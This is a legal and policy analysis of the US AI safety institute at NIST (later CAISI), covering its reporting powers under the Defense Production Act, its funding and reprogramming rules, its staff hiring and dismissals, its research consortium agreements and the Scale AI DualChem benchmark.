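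Bullock and colleagues found both objections "legally dubious". We agree with regard to reporting. Section 705 covers requests for information, and reporting on a model does not require a company to produce fewer models. The section also does not require the president to declare an emergency before requesting information.

The memorandum was more cautious about the form of the duty. BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994, and has rarely required reports with no end date. Bullock and colleagues also note that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to peacetime collection of industrial data under the section, which he considered an intrusion into private business. His objection has no legal force, but it shows that doubts about peacetime use predate the dispute over AI.

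Nobody had sued over the requirement by July 2024, and the revocation removed the most likely reason for a court to rule on it. In our view, the January 2024 survey had a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. The proposed quarterly reports were more vulnerable, because a court might have found that permanent safety reporting went beyond a study of industrial capacity.

#### Ball and Frazier on mandatory vetting

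The question returned in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new frontier models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the Defense Production Act was an unlikely basis for making such a system compulsory. They took the act's active parts in turn:

- Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other contracts.

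- Title III offers incentives, such as loan guarantees, for producing critical goods.

- Title VII, which contains section 705, is a collection of provisions that mostly help the government to administer the act.

They concluded that compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly under any of these. They also thought courts would probably reject two alternatives, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934.

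Their conclusion is compatible with the 2024 memorandum, because vetting a model goes much further than reporting on it. A developer that reports its test results keeps control of the model and the release date, but it loses some of that control if it must hand over the model. The government might argue that model weights are "property" it may inspect under section 705, but it would still have to connect the inspection to the administration of the act. Section 705 would also be of little use for delaying a release until the government had finished testing, since it doesn't let the government forbid a sale.

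BIS had described several direct connections between frontier models and national defense, so Ball and Frazier are less persuasive when they say there are few. A better objection is that connections this general would also cover much other commercial software, and a court might doubt that Congress intended section 705 to reach so far.

Their alternative was voluntary and needed no new law. Developers would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before release, and CAISI would pass any serious findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If that agency's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing response fund to help potential victims prepare.

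#### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, so the reporting power will lapse unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the act's temporary powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026, according to the December 2025 and February 2026 editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

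The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension in its August 2026 draft of a stopgap funding law. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* reported that President Trump signed the law on 2 September and that its funding runs until 11 December 2026 at the latest. If the final text kept the extension, it probably has the same end date.

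Section 705 extends the power to collect information for two years after the act ceases to be in effect. This may reduce the effect of a lapse, but we would not rely on it heavily, because Section 705 is itself among the provisions that expire. It also permits only inquiries that help to administer the act, and after a lapse there may be little left to administer.

### A guideline and a reporting duty without the order

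Consider the generative AI profile and the quarterly report that BIS proposed, and take away Executive Order 14110.

The instruction that prompted the profile no longer applies, and neither does its deadline. The profile still has legal support because section 22A covers guidelines of this kind whether or not a president has asked for them. NIST can leave the profile as it is, revise it or withdraw it. Companies could use or ignore the profile without breaking any rule in both December 2024 and February 2025.

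Without the order, no developer has to file the quarterly report, because that duty rested almost entirely on the order. It required Commerce to collect the information, specified what the reports had to contain and set the interim thresholds. BIS's rule might eventually have given the duty its own legal basis, but the rule was only proposed, and a proposed rule is not binding.

While the Defense Production Act is in force, BIS could send AI developers another survey if it could show that the questions served the act's purposes. Its authority comes from Section 705 of the act and the 2012 delegation to Commerce, which do not mention AI and did not depend on President Biden's order. BIS would not need a new executive order on AI, and it surveyed the sector in 1994, decades before Executive Order 14110.

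The director of NIST can withdraw the profile, but Congress would have to change the NIST Act to remove its legal basis. A new reporting duty would require a Secretary of Commerce willing to impose it and a Congress willing to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. Unlike a voluntary guideline, it would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

### What the revocation changed

The revocation cancelled the order's instructions but did not automatically cancel the documents agencies had written under them. Three days later President Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to NIST, it called for an action plan and a review of anything done under Executive Order 14110 that was or might be inconsistent with the new policy of American AI dominance. NIST's guidelines therefore remained available, but any of them could be revised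 or withdrawn.

The effects differed from one item to the next:

- **Finished guidelines.** We have found no notice withdrawing the generative AI profile or the companion on secure software development. Neither needed further action to stay in use.

- **The misuse guidance.** The public could comment on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 until March 2025, after the revocation. We have not found a final version. Work on the subject has continued under another title, because CAISSI's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift addresses one of the central problems in the misuse guidance.

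- **Testing environments.** Dioptra was already public, and the testbed clause in section 22A covers NIST's further work of this kind.

- **Developers' reports.** The instruction to collect these ended with the order. BIS's proposed rule had presented itself as a way of carrying out section 4.2, so the revocation removed its stated reason as well. The confidentiality rules in section 705 still apply to what companies submitted in 2024.

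The revocation therefore did the most damage to the order's requirements for companies. It did less to NIST's technical work, which mainly lost deadlines and political priority. Those losses can still matter a great deal to a small office, because a draft without a deadline or political support may never be finished, even if the agency has the authority to finish it.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

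The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. NIST lists more than a dozen areas where the plan recommends that the agency act, and several continue subjects from Executive Order 14110. The plan assigns NIST work on an "evaluations ecosystem", secure-by-design AI technologies and synthetic media in legal proceedings. It also covers biosecurity, AI incident response and the national security risks of frontier models.

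Other tasks were new or had a different emphasis. NIST was to encourage open-weight models, help organizations adopt AI, support secure data centers for military and intelligence use, and help ensure that frontier models protect free speech and "American values". For this last goal, the plan recommended revising NIST's risk management framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also recommended that CAISI examine Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

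If the proposed revision removed harmful bias, environmental effects and threats to the integrity of information from the framework alone, the framework would be inconsistent with its companion, the generative AI profile, which includes them among its 12 risks. The Secretary and the director of NIST have wide discretion over the wording of both documents, but the clause on bias testing in section 22A prevents them from dropping bias from NIST's AI work altogether.

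The plan has less formal force than an executive order because its actions are recommendations, which the president or the Secretary can turn into instructions. This makes little difference where NIST already has the power to act, as it does for evaluations and guidance on incidents. The doubts about NIST's work on foreign political influence also apply to the plan's version of that work.

The plan did not revive compulsory reporting, and the June 2026 order on early access to frontier models was also voluntary, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders could not check which legal powers it claimed.

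That month the White House's Super Intelligence Force asserted a different reporting duty. It told Axios that AI companies had a national security duty to report security incidents involving their models and that reporting was not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article mentions no means of enforcement or penalty. Section 705 might support a request for some of this information if BIS issued one, defined it properly and connected it to the Defense Production Act. A statement to the press does not create a legal duty, so a company that ignored the statement would break the law only if a statute, regulation or contract already required it to report.

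## Paying for the institute and hiring its staff

NIST has the statutory power to test AI models, but it also needs money that Congress has appropriated for such work. The office's known funding is about $10 million a year from NIST's research account and one $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. The yearly money is lawful, but NIST could redirect most of it after giving Congress 15 days' notice. The award's legal basis is weaker, and NIST has to repay at least some of it.

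### The rules on moving federal money

An agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress made it for (31 U.S.C. 1301). An expense that Congress did not list is lawful if it reasonably serves the appropriation's purpose, no law prohibits it, and no other appropriation covers it more specifically. NIST could therefore use research money to rent computers for testing a model.

Congress provides NIST's research money mostly as a lump sum, which NIST can divide among its offices. The account, called Scientific and Technical Research and Services, received about $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Federal Budget IQ.

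In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review an agency's decision to end a programme it had funded from a lump sum. The Indian Health Service had used the money to treat disabled children in the Southwest, and later ended the programme to use its resources elsewhere. Congress knew about the programme, but no statute required it. We think a court would treat a decision to stop funding the office in much the same way.

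An agency can move money within an account, which is called reprogramming, without special permission from Congress unless a statute restricts it. It needs statutory authority to transfer money between accounts (31 U.S.C. 1532). Each year's Commerce appropriations act lets the department transfer up to 5 percent of one appropriation in the act to another, as long as the receiving appropriation does not grow by more than 10 percent.

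The same acts require notice of many reprogrammings. Under section 505 of the fiscal 2024 act, the department had to notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 15 days before a reprogramming that would do any of the following:

- create or eliminate a programme, project or activity;

- reorganize or rename an office;

- add more than $500,000 or 10 percent to an existing programme, whichever is less;

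- cut a programme's money or staff by 10 percent;

- increase funds for an activity for which Congress had denied or restricted them.

Congress includes much the same provision every year. Because it mentions renaming, it could apply to the changes of June 2025 and autumn 2026, but only if they involved a reprogramming of funds. We have found no public record of whether the department notified the committees of either change.

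The committees cannot legally veto a reprogramming, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a law. But agencies seldom go ahead over a committee's objection, because the same committee drafts their next budget.

### An example in dollars

Suppose NIST has allotted $10 million to the office and $60 million (an invented figure) to a programme on measuring materials, both from the research account. The director wants to move $3 million from that programme to the office. This example uses the thresholds in the fiscal 2024 act.

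Moving money from the materials programme to the office is a reprogramming, because the money stays in one account. It satisfies the purpose rule because the account covers both kinds of research. Ten percent of the office's budget would be $1 million, so the lower threshold of $500,000 applies and NIST must give notice. The materials programme would lose 5 percent of its budget, which would not require notice on its own.

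A new director who disliked the office could use the same procedure to move the $3 million out of it, cutting its budget by 30 percent. The committees would have 15 days to object. The size of a $400,000 shift in either direction would not by itself require notice.

The result depends on what counts as a programme. If the committees treated all of NIST's AI work as one programme, the director could move $3 million to the office from another AI project without crossing the threshold for additions. Using money from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, would be a transfer and would need separate legal authority.

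### What an explanatory statement can require

The office's funding figures come mainly from explanatory statements, in which the leaders of the Appropriations Committees describe how agencies should divide the money in a spending act. According to Federal Budget IQ, the fiscal 2026 statement directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement and allowed "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI.

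These directions have less legal force than the act itself. Section 4 of the fiscal 2026 bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, gave the statement the same effect as a joint explanatory statement of a conference committee, the group that reconciles House and Senate bills. Such statements are not law, so Section 4 does not make the $10 million a statutory amount. A figure binds an agency if the act contains it or expressly incorporates it.

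The wording would do little to protect CAISI's funding even if it were binding. "Up to $10,000,000" is a maximum, so NIST could comply while spending nothing on CAISI. The $55 million is a minimum, but NIST could meet it entirely through AI work in its other laboratories.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits an administration's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but it would do little to protect the office if NIST spent that money on other research.

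### The yearly money, from 2023 to December 2026

We have found no public document that identifies which funds paid for the institute's first months. The most likely source is NIST's research account, because NIST had not yet received any money for the institute. The government was then running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that extends the previous year's funding. Such laws normally prohibit agencies from starting activities that had no funding the year before. NIST's best argument for complying with this rule would be that it already had money for AI measurement and was continuing that work in a new office. This seems reasonable for a small staff preparing guidelines, but it would have been harder to defend for a large testing programme.

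In a January 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, four senators requested $10 million in dedicated funding to establish the institute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that the senators expected NIST to spend it on additional staff, testing environments and joint research partnerships.

Congress agreed to the sum that March. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the senators welcomed $10 million in "initial funding" in the fiscal 2024 bill. Congress appears to have directed this spending in the statement accompanying the bill, as it did in 2026, with the money coming from NIST's research account.

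For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration requested an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing, including the institute, according to Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular Commerce bill for that year, according to Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Such a resolution generally repeats the previous year's funding, so it did not give the institute an increase of the size requested.

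The table gives the office's known funding up to December 2026.

| Period | Money for the office | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2024 | No published figure | Probably NIST's research account |
| Fiscal 2024 | $10 million | NIST's research account |
| July 2024 | $10 million, once | Technology Modernization Fund |
| Fiscal 2025 | No separate figure found | Full-year continuing resolution |
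| Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | NIST's research account |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | About $2 million, if funding continues at $10 million a year | Stopgap funding law |

The last row is our estimate. The stopgap law signed in September 2026 covers at most 72 days, about a fifth of the new fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) had proposed a fiscal 2027 bill with $77.3 billion for commerce, justice and science agencies together, but we cannot tell from that total how much the office would receive. We have found no enacted full-year figure for fiscal 2027.

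Published estimates of the office's budget differ partly because some leave out the modernization award. The Associated Press reported $10 million a year, while Transformer included part of the award and reported about $15 million for 2026. Transformer also reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money. Both outlets' comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

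Representative Jay Obernolte, who supports the office, said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and the White House science adviser told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources.

### The Technology Modernization Fund award

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help agencies improve or replace outdated computer systems. Agencies propose projects to a board led by the federal chief information officer, and the General Services Administration (GSA) manages the money. GSA announced the institute's award in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*. GSA argued that agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them, and that a central testing resource could save the government billions of dollars.

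#### One award or two?

In July 2026 Transformer described part of CAISI's funding as a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. This is almost certainly the 2024 award. The fund's *Our investments* lists one unclassified project at NIST, and the project's page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, gives the same amount and a start date of July 2024. The fund does not publish details of classified awards, so there could be a second one. But a second award of exactly the same size would be a considerable coincidence, and Transformer did not mention one.

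The 2024 award still counted as funding in 2026 because NIST was spending it gradually. In one version of the fund's list, NIST had obligated, or legally committed, $5,776,703. That version includes a project that began in December 2025, so NIST still had about $4.2 million uncommitted that month or later. The current project page lists obligations of $6,229,842, which leaves about $3.8 million. Transformer's figure of $15 million for the year is therefore best treated as approximate.

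OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund* reproduces the documents the White House budget office uses to release the fund's money. The first version for fiscal 2026 included a planned transfer of $4.3 million to the Commerce Department for this project, and the next version reduced it to zero without explanation. The change might at first suggest that the Trump administration cancelled part of the award.

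We think NIST had probably received the money already. The fund's page shows NIST has received the full $10 million. The revised document also reduced a planned payment for a nuclear emergency project to zero, and the fund lists that project as fully paid too. The fund began the fiscal year with about $15 million less than the first version estimated, which is consistent with some payments going out early.

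#### How much NIST must repay

The award is partly or wholly a loan. Agencies must repay the fund under a written agreement, according to *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO had concluded in 2022 that the agreement could require less than full repayment.

From February 2024, GSA required new projects to repay at least 50 percent of their awards unless GSA and the White House budget office approved an exception. NIST received its award five months later, so it should owe between $5 million and $10 million if it had no exception. We have not found the repayment rate in NIST's agreement. GSA began to prioritize full repayment in May 2025, but only for new investments.

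The fund reports that NIST has repaid 20 percent of the repayment it expects, rather than of the original award. If NIST received no exception, it would have repaid between $1 million and $2 million and still owe between $4 million and $8 million. Under the fund's guidelines, repayment normally begins within a year of the first transfer and ends within five years, so NIST may be paying until about 2029.

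NIST will probably have to make these payments from later appropriations, since free guidance and test results bring in no revenue. Taking the money from the office's share of the research account would leave the office less to spend on staff and computing. NIST could also spread the cost across its other programmes.

The office should not count on another award from the Technology Modernization Fund, because the fund cannot make new investments without an authorization, though it can still collect repayments. Washington Examiner's *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reported that the authorization lapsed on 12 December 2025. Congress must then have extended it, because GAO gave the end of September 2026 as the new expiry date.

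### Winfree's claims about money

In October 2024, Winfree made three claims in National Review about the institute's money. The documents contradict the first in substance, give some support to the second, and do not support the third.

#### That Congress never appropriated money

Winfree wrote that Congress "has never appropriated any funding for" the institute, but seven months earlier the senators had publicly welcomed $10 million for it. His statement is defensible only if it means that no appropriations act had a separate line naming the institute. NIST did not need such a line to pay for the institute.

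Supporters of the institute also used these terms loosely. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) described the $10 million as "authorized" for fiscal 2024, while objecting that Congress had not formally authorized the institute. The two statements are consistent if the first means that the money was appropriated.

#### That the institute misused the modernization fund

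The institute received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, and the budget documents cite the fund's 2017 statute as the authority for the payment. The fund's board had to recommend the project, and GSA had to make a written agreement with the Commerce Department. Winfree says the institute "diverted" money that Congress had meant for technology upgrades, but "diverted" is misleading because the institute could not take money from the fund.

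His objection about purpose is stronger. GAO describes the Technology Modernization Fund as a way to improve, retire or replace existing computer systems, and the institute was a new office with no old system to replace. The fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) acknowledged that the portfolio was expanding "beyond traditional modernization efforts". GSA described the award as support for the institute's growth, which sounds more like general funding than a computer project.

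The government's best reply is that agencies needed reliable tests to modernize with AI. After inviting AI proposals, the fund had received 40 inquiries from agencies and concluded that civilian agencies wanted guidance. Helping the Department of Labor choose a safe AI system for processing claims is directly related to improving federal systems, but studying whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon is much less so, even if a federal agency might later buy the model.

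We think the award was defensible to the extent it paid for tools and guidance for federal agencies. Using it for the institute's general research would be doubtful, and the published spending totals do not separate these uses. GAO's 2026 report did not question the award, but its audit covered savings and competition for contracts, so we do not treat this as approval.

The Trump administration has also used the fund for AI testing. In December 2025 the Department of Energy began a $28.4 million project that includes infrastructure for building and testing AI models for nuclear security, according to the fund's list. The project also modernizes existing emergency systems, so it fits the fund's purpose more closely. Still, both administrations have treated AI testing as a permitted use of the fund.

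#### That $337 million came from rural broadband

The third claim concerned the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet service. Winfree wrote, without giving a source, that the government had repurposed $337 million of the programme's money and that the institute "appears to be benefiting".

We have found no document showing that the institute received any of this $337 million, which is more than 33 times its appropriation for fiscal 2024. If the institute had received all of it, it would have had little reason to seek a $10 million award from the modernization fund, and later accounts of its budget would be grossly wrong.

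Moving broadband money to NIST would also have required authority from a law other than the yearly appropriations act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, runs the broadband programme with money from the 2021 infrastructure law. Sending that money to NIST would have been a transfer between accounts, and the department's yearly transfer authority covers only money appropriated in the yearly act. We don't know where Winfree's figure came from. It may refer to a real change within the broadband programme, but it should not appear in an account of the institute's funding without better evidence.

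### Hiring technical staff

Funding alone does not let NIST hire the people it wants. In ordinary federal hiring, candidates compete openly and are ranked, and military veterans receive preference. This can take months, and the salary may be far below what an AI company would pay. NIST can bypass parts of this process in several ways, none of which requires a statute that names the institute.

The first is direct hire, which lets agencies skip the ranking process and veterans' preference for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, may permit it under 5 U.S.C. 3304. The office did so for a group of AI-related jobs in December 2023, after Executive Order 14110 called for faster hiring. The order's revocation did not repeal the statute, but the office can withdraw its permission.

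Under 15 U.S.C. 275, NIST may also appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the usual rules on appointment and pay. The limit covers the whole of NIST, so the office has to compete for these places with other fields, such as quantum computing. Congress enacted the authority in August 2022, and it will expire in August 2027 unless Congress extends it. For other staff, NIST can use a personnel system with broad pay bands, which gives managers more freedom over salaries than the standard federal scale.

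The institute can also draw on temporary fellows for expertise. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and certain nonprofit organizations lend employees to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. The agency and the home institution can share the cost. A for-profit AI company cannot lend an engineer under this act, and federal law generally prohibits agencies from accepting free labour.

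Fellows can bring skills that NIST could not otherwise afford, but they leave when their assignments end. An outside employer may also continue paying part of their salary, and that employer might have an interest in the office's work. According to MeriTalk, a Senate bill of February 2026 would require audits of temporary fellows and widen hiring authority for AI experts.

Winfree also objected to the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, and to the institute's recruitment of cultural anthropologists. These choices don't affect whether NIST had the authority to hire, though a reader might reasonably question them. NIST can appoint qualified people with unusual views about risk, and a later director can set different priorities.

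The uncertain budget probably affects hiring more than the rules do. The modernization award can pay a researcher's salary for a time, but NIST needs continuing funding to keep that person. For illustration, if each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computers or contracts. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

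### The dismissals of early 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government. Probation usually covers an employee's first year in the regular civil service, when the agency can dismiss them through a short procedure and they have only limited rights of appeal. People appointed under special hiring authorities may wait two years for full appeal rights.

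The institute was unusually exposed because it was so new. It received its first dedicated funding in March 2024. A researcher who started that June on an ordinary appointment would have been only eight months into a one-year probation in mid-February 2025. Employees who had moved from other NIST laboratories were safer if they had already completed their probation.

That February, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees and that the institute could lose many of its staff. We have not found an official count of how many it lost. The office survived, and Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer.

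The administration did not need to close the institute or cite AI policy to dismiss these employees. The main legal dispute was over who had made the decision. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had unlawfully directed other agencies to dismiss workers, but he did not order the agencies to rehire them. An agency can still dismiss its own probationary employees if it makes the decision itself and follows the rules.

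Most staff who joined in 2024 and stayed have now completed probation. NIST would need a reason related to conduct or performance to dismiss one of them individually, and the employee could appeal. If the Secretary abolished the office, NIST could move its staff to other laboratories or lay them off through a reduction in force, which has its own rules on notice and seniority. People hired in 2026 are as exposed to dismissal during probation as their colleagues were in early 2025.

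## The research consortium and the Scale AI agreement

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with an outside organization lets NIST obtain staff time, software and expertise that its budget does not cover. The institute used CRADAs to build a research consortium of more than 280 members. Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models, used one to develop a chemistry benchmark with the office. A statute that Congress passed in 1986 gives these agreements a firm legal basis. The partners have less security, because NIST can ask them to accept new terms when an administration's priorities change.

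### How a CRADA works

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* allows an agency to let the director of any laboratory it operates sign a CRADA. A facility counts as a laboratory if research, development or engineering by federal employees is a substantial part of its purpose, so NIST qualifies. The partner can be a company, a university, a foundation, a state government or almost any other organization.

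The parties must agree on specified research that is consistent with the laboratory's mission. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a standard form, puts the details in an attached research plan. The form names NIST as the government's party, so an agreement that uses it stays in force when the Secretary renames an office inside NIST.

The Secretary of Commerce can reserve 30 days to reject a proposed agreement or require changes, and must explain either decision to the laboratory in writing. Laboratory directors must give special consideration to small businesses. They must also prefer American firms that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially in the United States, though this preference has little effect when the product is a set of test questions.

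#### Why NIST may receive money but not pay it

Both sides of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner can contribute money. The statute's definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts and "cooperative agreements", a form of federal funding similar to a grant, because Congress has separate rules for both. If NIST could pay a partner through a CRADA, it could buy research without making suppliers compete for the work.

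Outside help could also let an agency grow beyond the budget Congress gave it, and two general laws guard against this. Officials who receive money for the government must normally deposit it in the Treasury (31 U.S.C. 3302), and agencies may not accept voluntary services except in emergencies (31 U.S.C. 1342). Federal auditors have allowed unpaid work if the worker first waives any claim to payment, but an agency that relied on such work for its core functions would still risk an objection that it was supplementing its budget without permission.

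Section 3710a gives that permission by allowing a laboratory to "accept, retain, and use funds, personnel, services, and property" from its partner. NIST can keep the money and spend it on the project, including on hiring people who do not count toward the agency's staffing limits.

An AI company that wants to lend NIST an engineer for six months to build testing software cannot use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A CRADA can include her if the software is part of the research plan, but NIST could not then assign her unrelated work.

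#### Inventions and confidential information

A partner may keep the patent on an invention that its own employees make alone. In return, the government normally receives a free, permanent licence to use the invention. If a NIST employee helped to make an invention, NIST can license or assign the patent to the partner, and must offer the partner an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. The government again keeps a free licence. In exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government can require the partner to license the invention to others.

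The confidentiality rules matter more for AI testing. NIST may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner, and the statute sets no end date for this protection. If the joint research produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the director of NIST may protect it for up to five years after its development, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021, the agency has been able to authorize protection for up to 30 years if the information, for example on nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

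A benchmark loses much of its value once developers can train their models on the questions. If a company writes the questions and supplies them to NIST as confidential commercial information, NIST must keep them secret indefinitely. If the company and NIST develop them together in October 2026, the basic protection expires by October 2031. An extension to 30 years would be hard to justify, because the statute allows extra time only for commercialization, and the secrecy is meant to keep the test valid. To keep the questions secret after the basic protection expires, NIST would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

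This protection depends on a CRADA. A memorandum of understanding, which NIST used in 2024 for access to unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models, does not automatically provide it.

### The consortium

NIST invited organizations to join the consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after Vice President Harris announced the institute. Under its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), applicants sent a letter describing their intended role, their expertise and any products or data they would bring. NIST took complete letters in order of arrival, and each organization it selected had to sign a consortium CRADA. NIST could offer a different agreement to organizations that the law bars from signing one.

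More than 600 letters had arrived by mid-January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started in February with more than 200 members, NIST reported, and later passed 280. NIST's list shows a varied membership that includes Anthropic, Apple, Boeing, Carnegie Mellon University and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company.

NIST expected members to offer expertise in at least one of 17 areas, from red-teaming to psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits). It also wanted models, data, infrastructure, and space for researchers and workshops. Several of the consortium's nine tasks closely followed Executive Order 14110, including work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments, and tools for authenticating digital content.

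The notice described the project as serving the order's "priorities and taskings", but it cited sections 3710a, 22A and 272 as legal authority, all of which remained in force after the order ended.

The consortium's output is harder to identify. In its May 2026 release, NIST credits the consortium with laying "a foundation for global AI metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement) but does not name a finished document. Members may have contributed to NIST's 2024 guidelines, whose subjects overlapped with the consortium's tasks.

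The work also seems to have slowed or stopped for a time. NIST's May 2026 notice described the research as continuing, but two months later the *AI Consortium FAQs* said NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. NIST was also restarting a task group on chemical and biological security.

### Did the law on advisory committees apply?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates groups that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Such a group needs a charter, a balanced membership and, in most cases, public meetings announced in advance. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the 2020 AI act, works under these rules. Section 3710a contains no exemption from them. The rules would have been awkward for a consortium with hundreds of members, many of whom might want to share confidential information.

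Whether the act applies depends on what the members did together. It concerns a group's collective advice, so it generally does not cover people who each offer their own view, or meetings to exchange facts. If 30 companies in a task group run the same test on their own models and send NIST the data, they are doing research, and the act probably does not apply. If they vote on how much risk NIST's guidelines should treat as acceptable, they are giving the agency collective advice, and the act might well apply.

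Some of the consortium's tasks, such as building a testing environment, were technical work, but developing guidance for NIST to adopt looks more like advising. NIST could reply that members signed agreements to carry out joint research and contributed staff and data to it. It could also reply that it made the final decision on everything it published, but that argument is weak, since agencies usually make the final decision after hearing from an advisory committee too.

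As NIST described it, the consortium was probably a research partnership outside the act, though an individual task group could have fallen under it. This is one of the few legal doubts about the office that someone could plausibly take to court, because a person who is refused access to an advisory committee's meetings or papers can sue. A court would most likely order NIST to release papers or follow the procedures it had skipped, which would not by itself end the research.

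### New terms for the members

In March 2025 the press reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. It no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, which were all in the 2023 notice, among the skills NIST wanted, and it asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

On 29 May 2026, NIST formally renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium (NIST, 2026). In 2023, the consortium's measurement work was meant to promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The corresponding sentence in the 2026 notice refers only to "the development and use of AI".

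The supporting policies had changed too. The new notice relied on President Trump's January 2025 order and claimed that the AI Action Plan had "mandated" the work, although the plan only makes recommendations. It also cited the 2020 act that created section 22A. New members still had to sign CRADAs, so both administrations used the same kind of agreement for different aims.

Some older subjects remained. One of the six task groups planned for 2026 will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models. NIST also continued to welcome foreign organizations. When a company is under foreign control, section 3710a requires the laboratory director to consider, where appropriate, whether the foreign country lets American organizations join similar agreements.

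A CRADA is a contract, so NIST could not change a signed one on its own. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST told them they must sign an amendment accepting the changes. A member that disliked the new aims could refuse, but would presumably have to leave the consortium.

The amendment also limits what members may say in public. According to the NIST FAQs of July 2026, they may describe the consortium only in a prescribed paragraph, which includes a statement that NIST does not endorse any product. They may repost NIST's announcements. Members who plan to publish an op-ed or another outside article must send NIST the draft for review and clearance.

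NIST has a good reason to stop companies from presenting their membership as an endorsement. Requiring clearance for an article that criticizes federal AI policy would be harder to defend, because the government generally cannot require people to give up unrelated speech in exchange for a benefit. It is unclear from the FAQs whether the requirement covers such articles. The restrictions also fit poorly with the 2023 promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

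NIST had the stronger position in setting these terms because it drafted one text for hundreds of members and could do without almost any one of them. It would have had more trouble if many had refused at once, since the consortium depends on the staff, data and models that members bring.

### Scale AI and DualChem

Scale signed its CRADA in February 2025, after the revocation of Executive Order 14110 but while the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The DualChem benchmark appeared 20 months later.

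#### What each side supplied

Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, credits Scale with the evaluation expertise. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale then tested more than 30 models. CAISSI and other government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

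Neither account mentions a payment, and NIST could not have paid Scale under the CRADA. Scale had other reasons to take part, because it builds testing systems for governments and companies. Fenkell said Scale could repeat the exercise in any field to give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". NIST would need a procurement contract to pay for that work, and Scale would normally have to compete for it.

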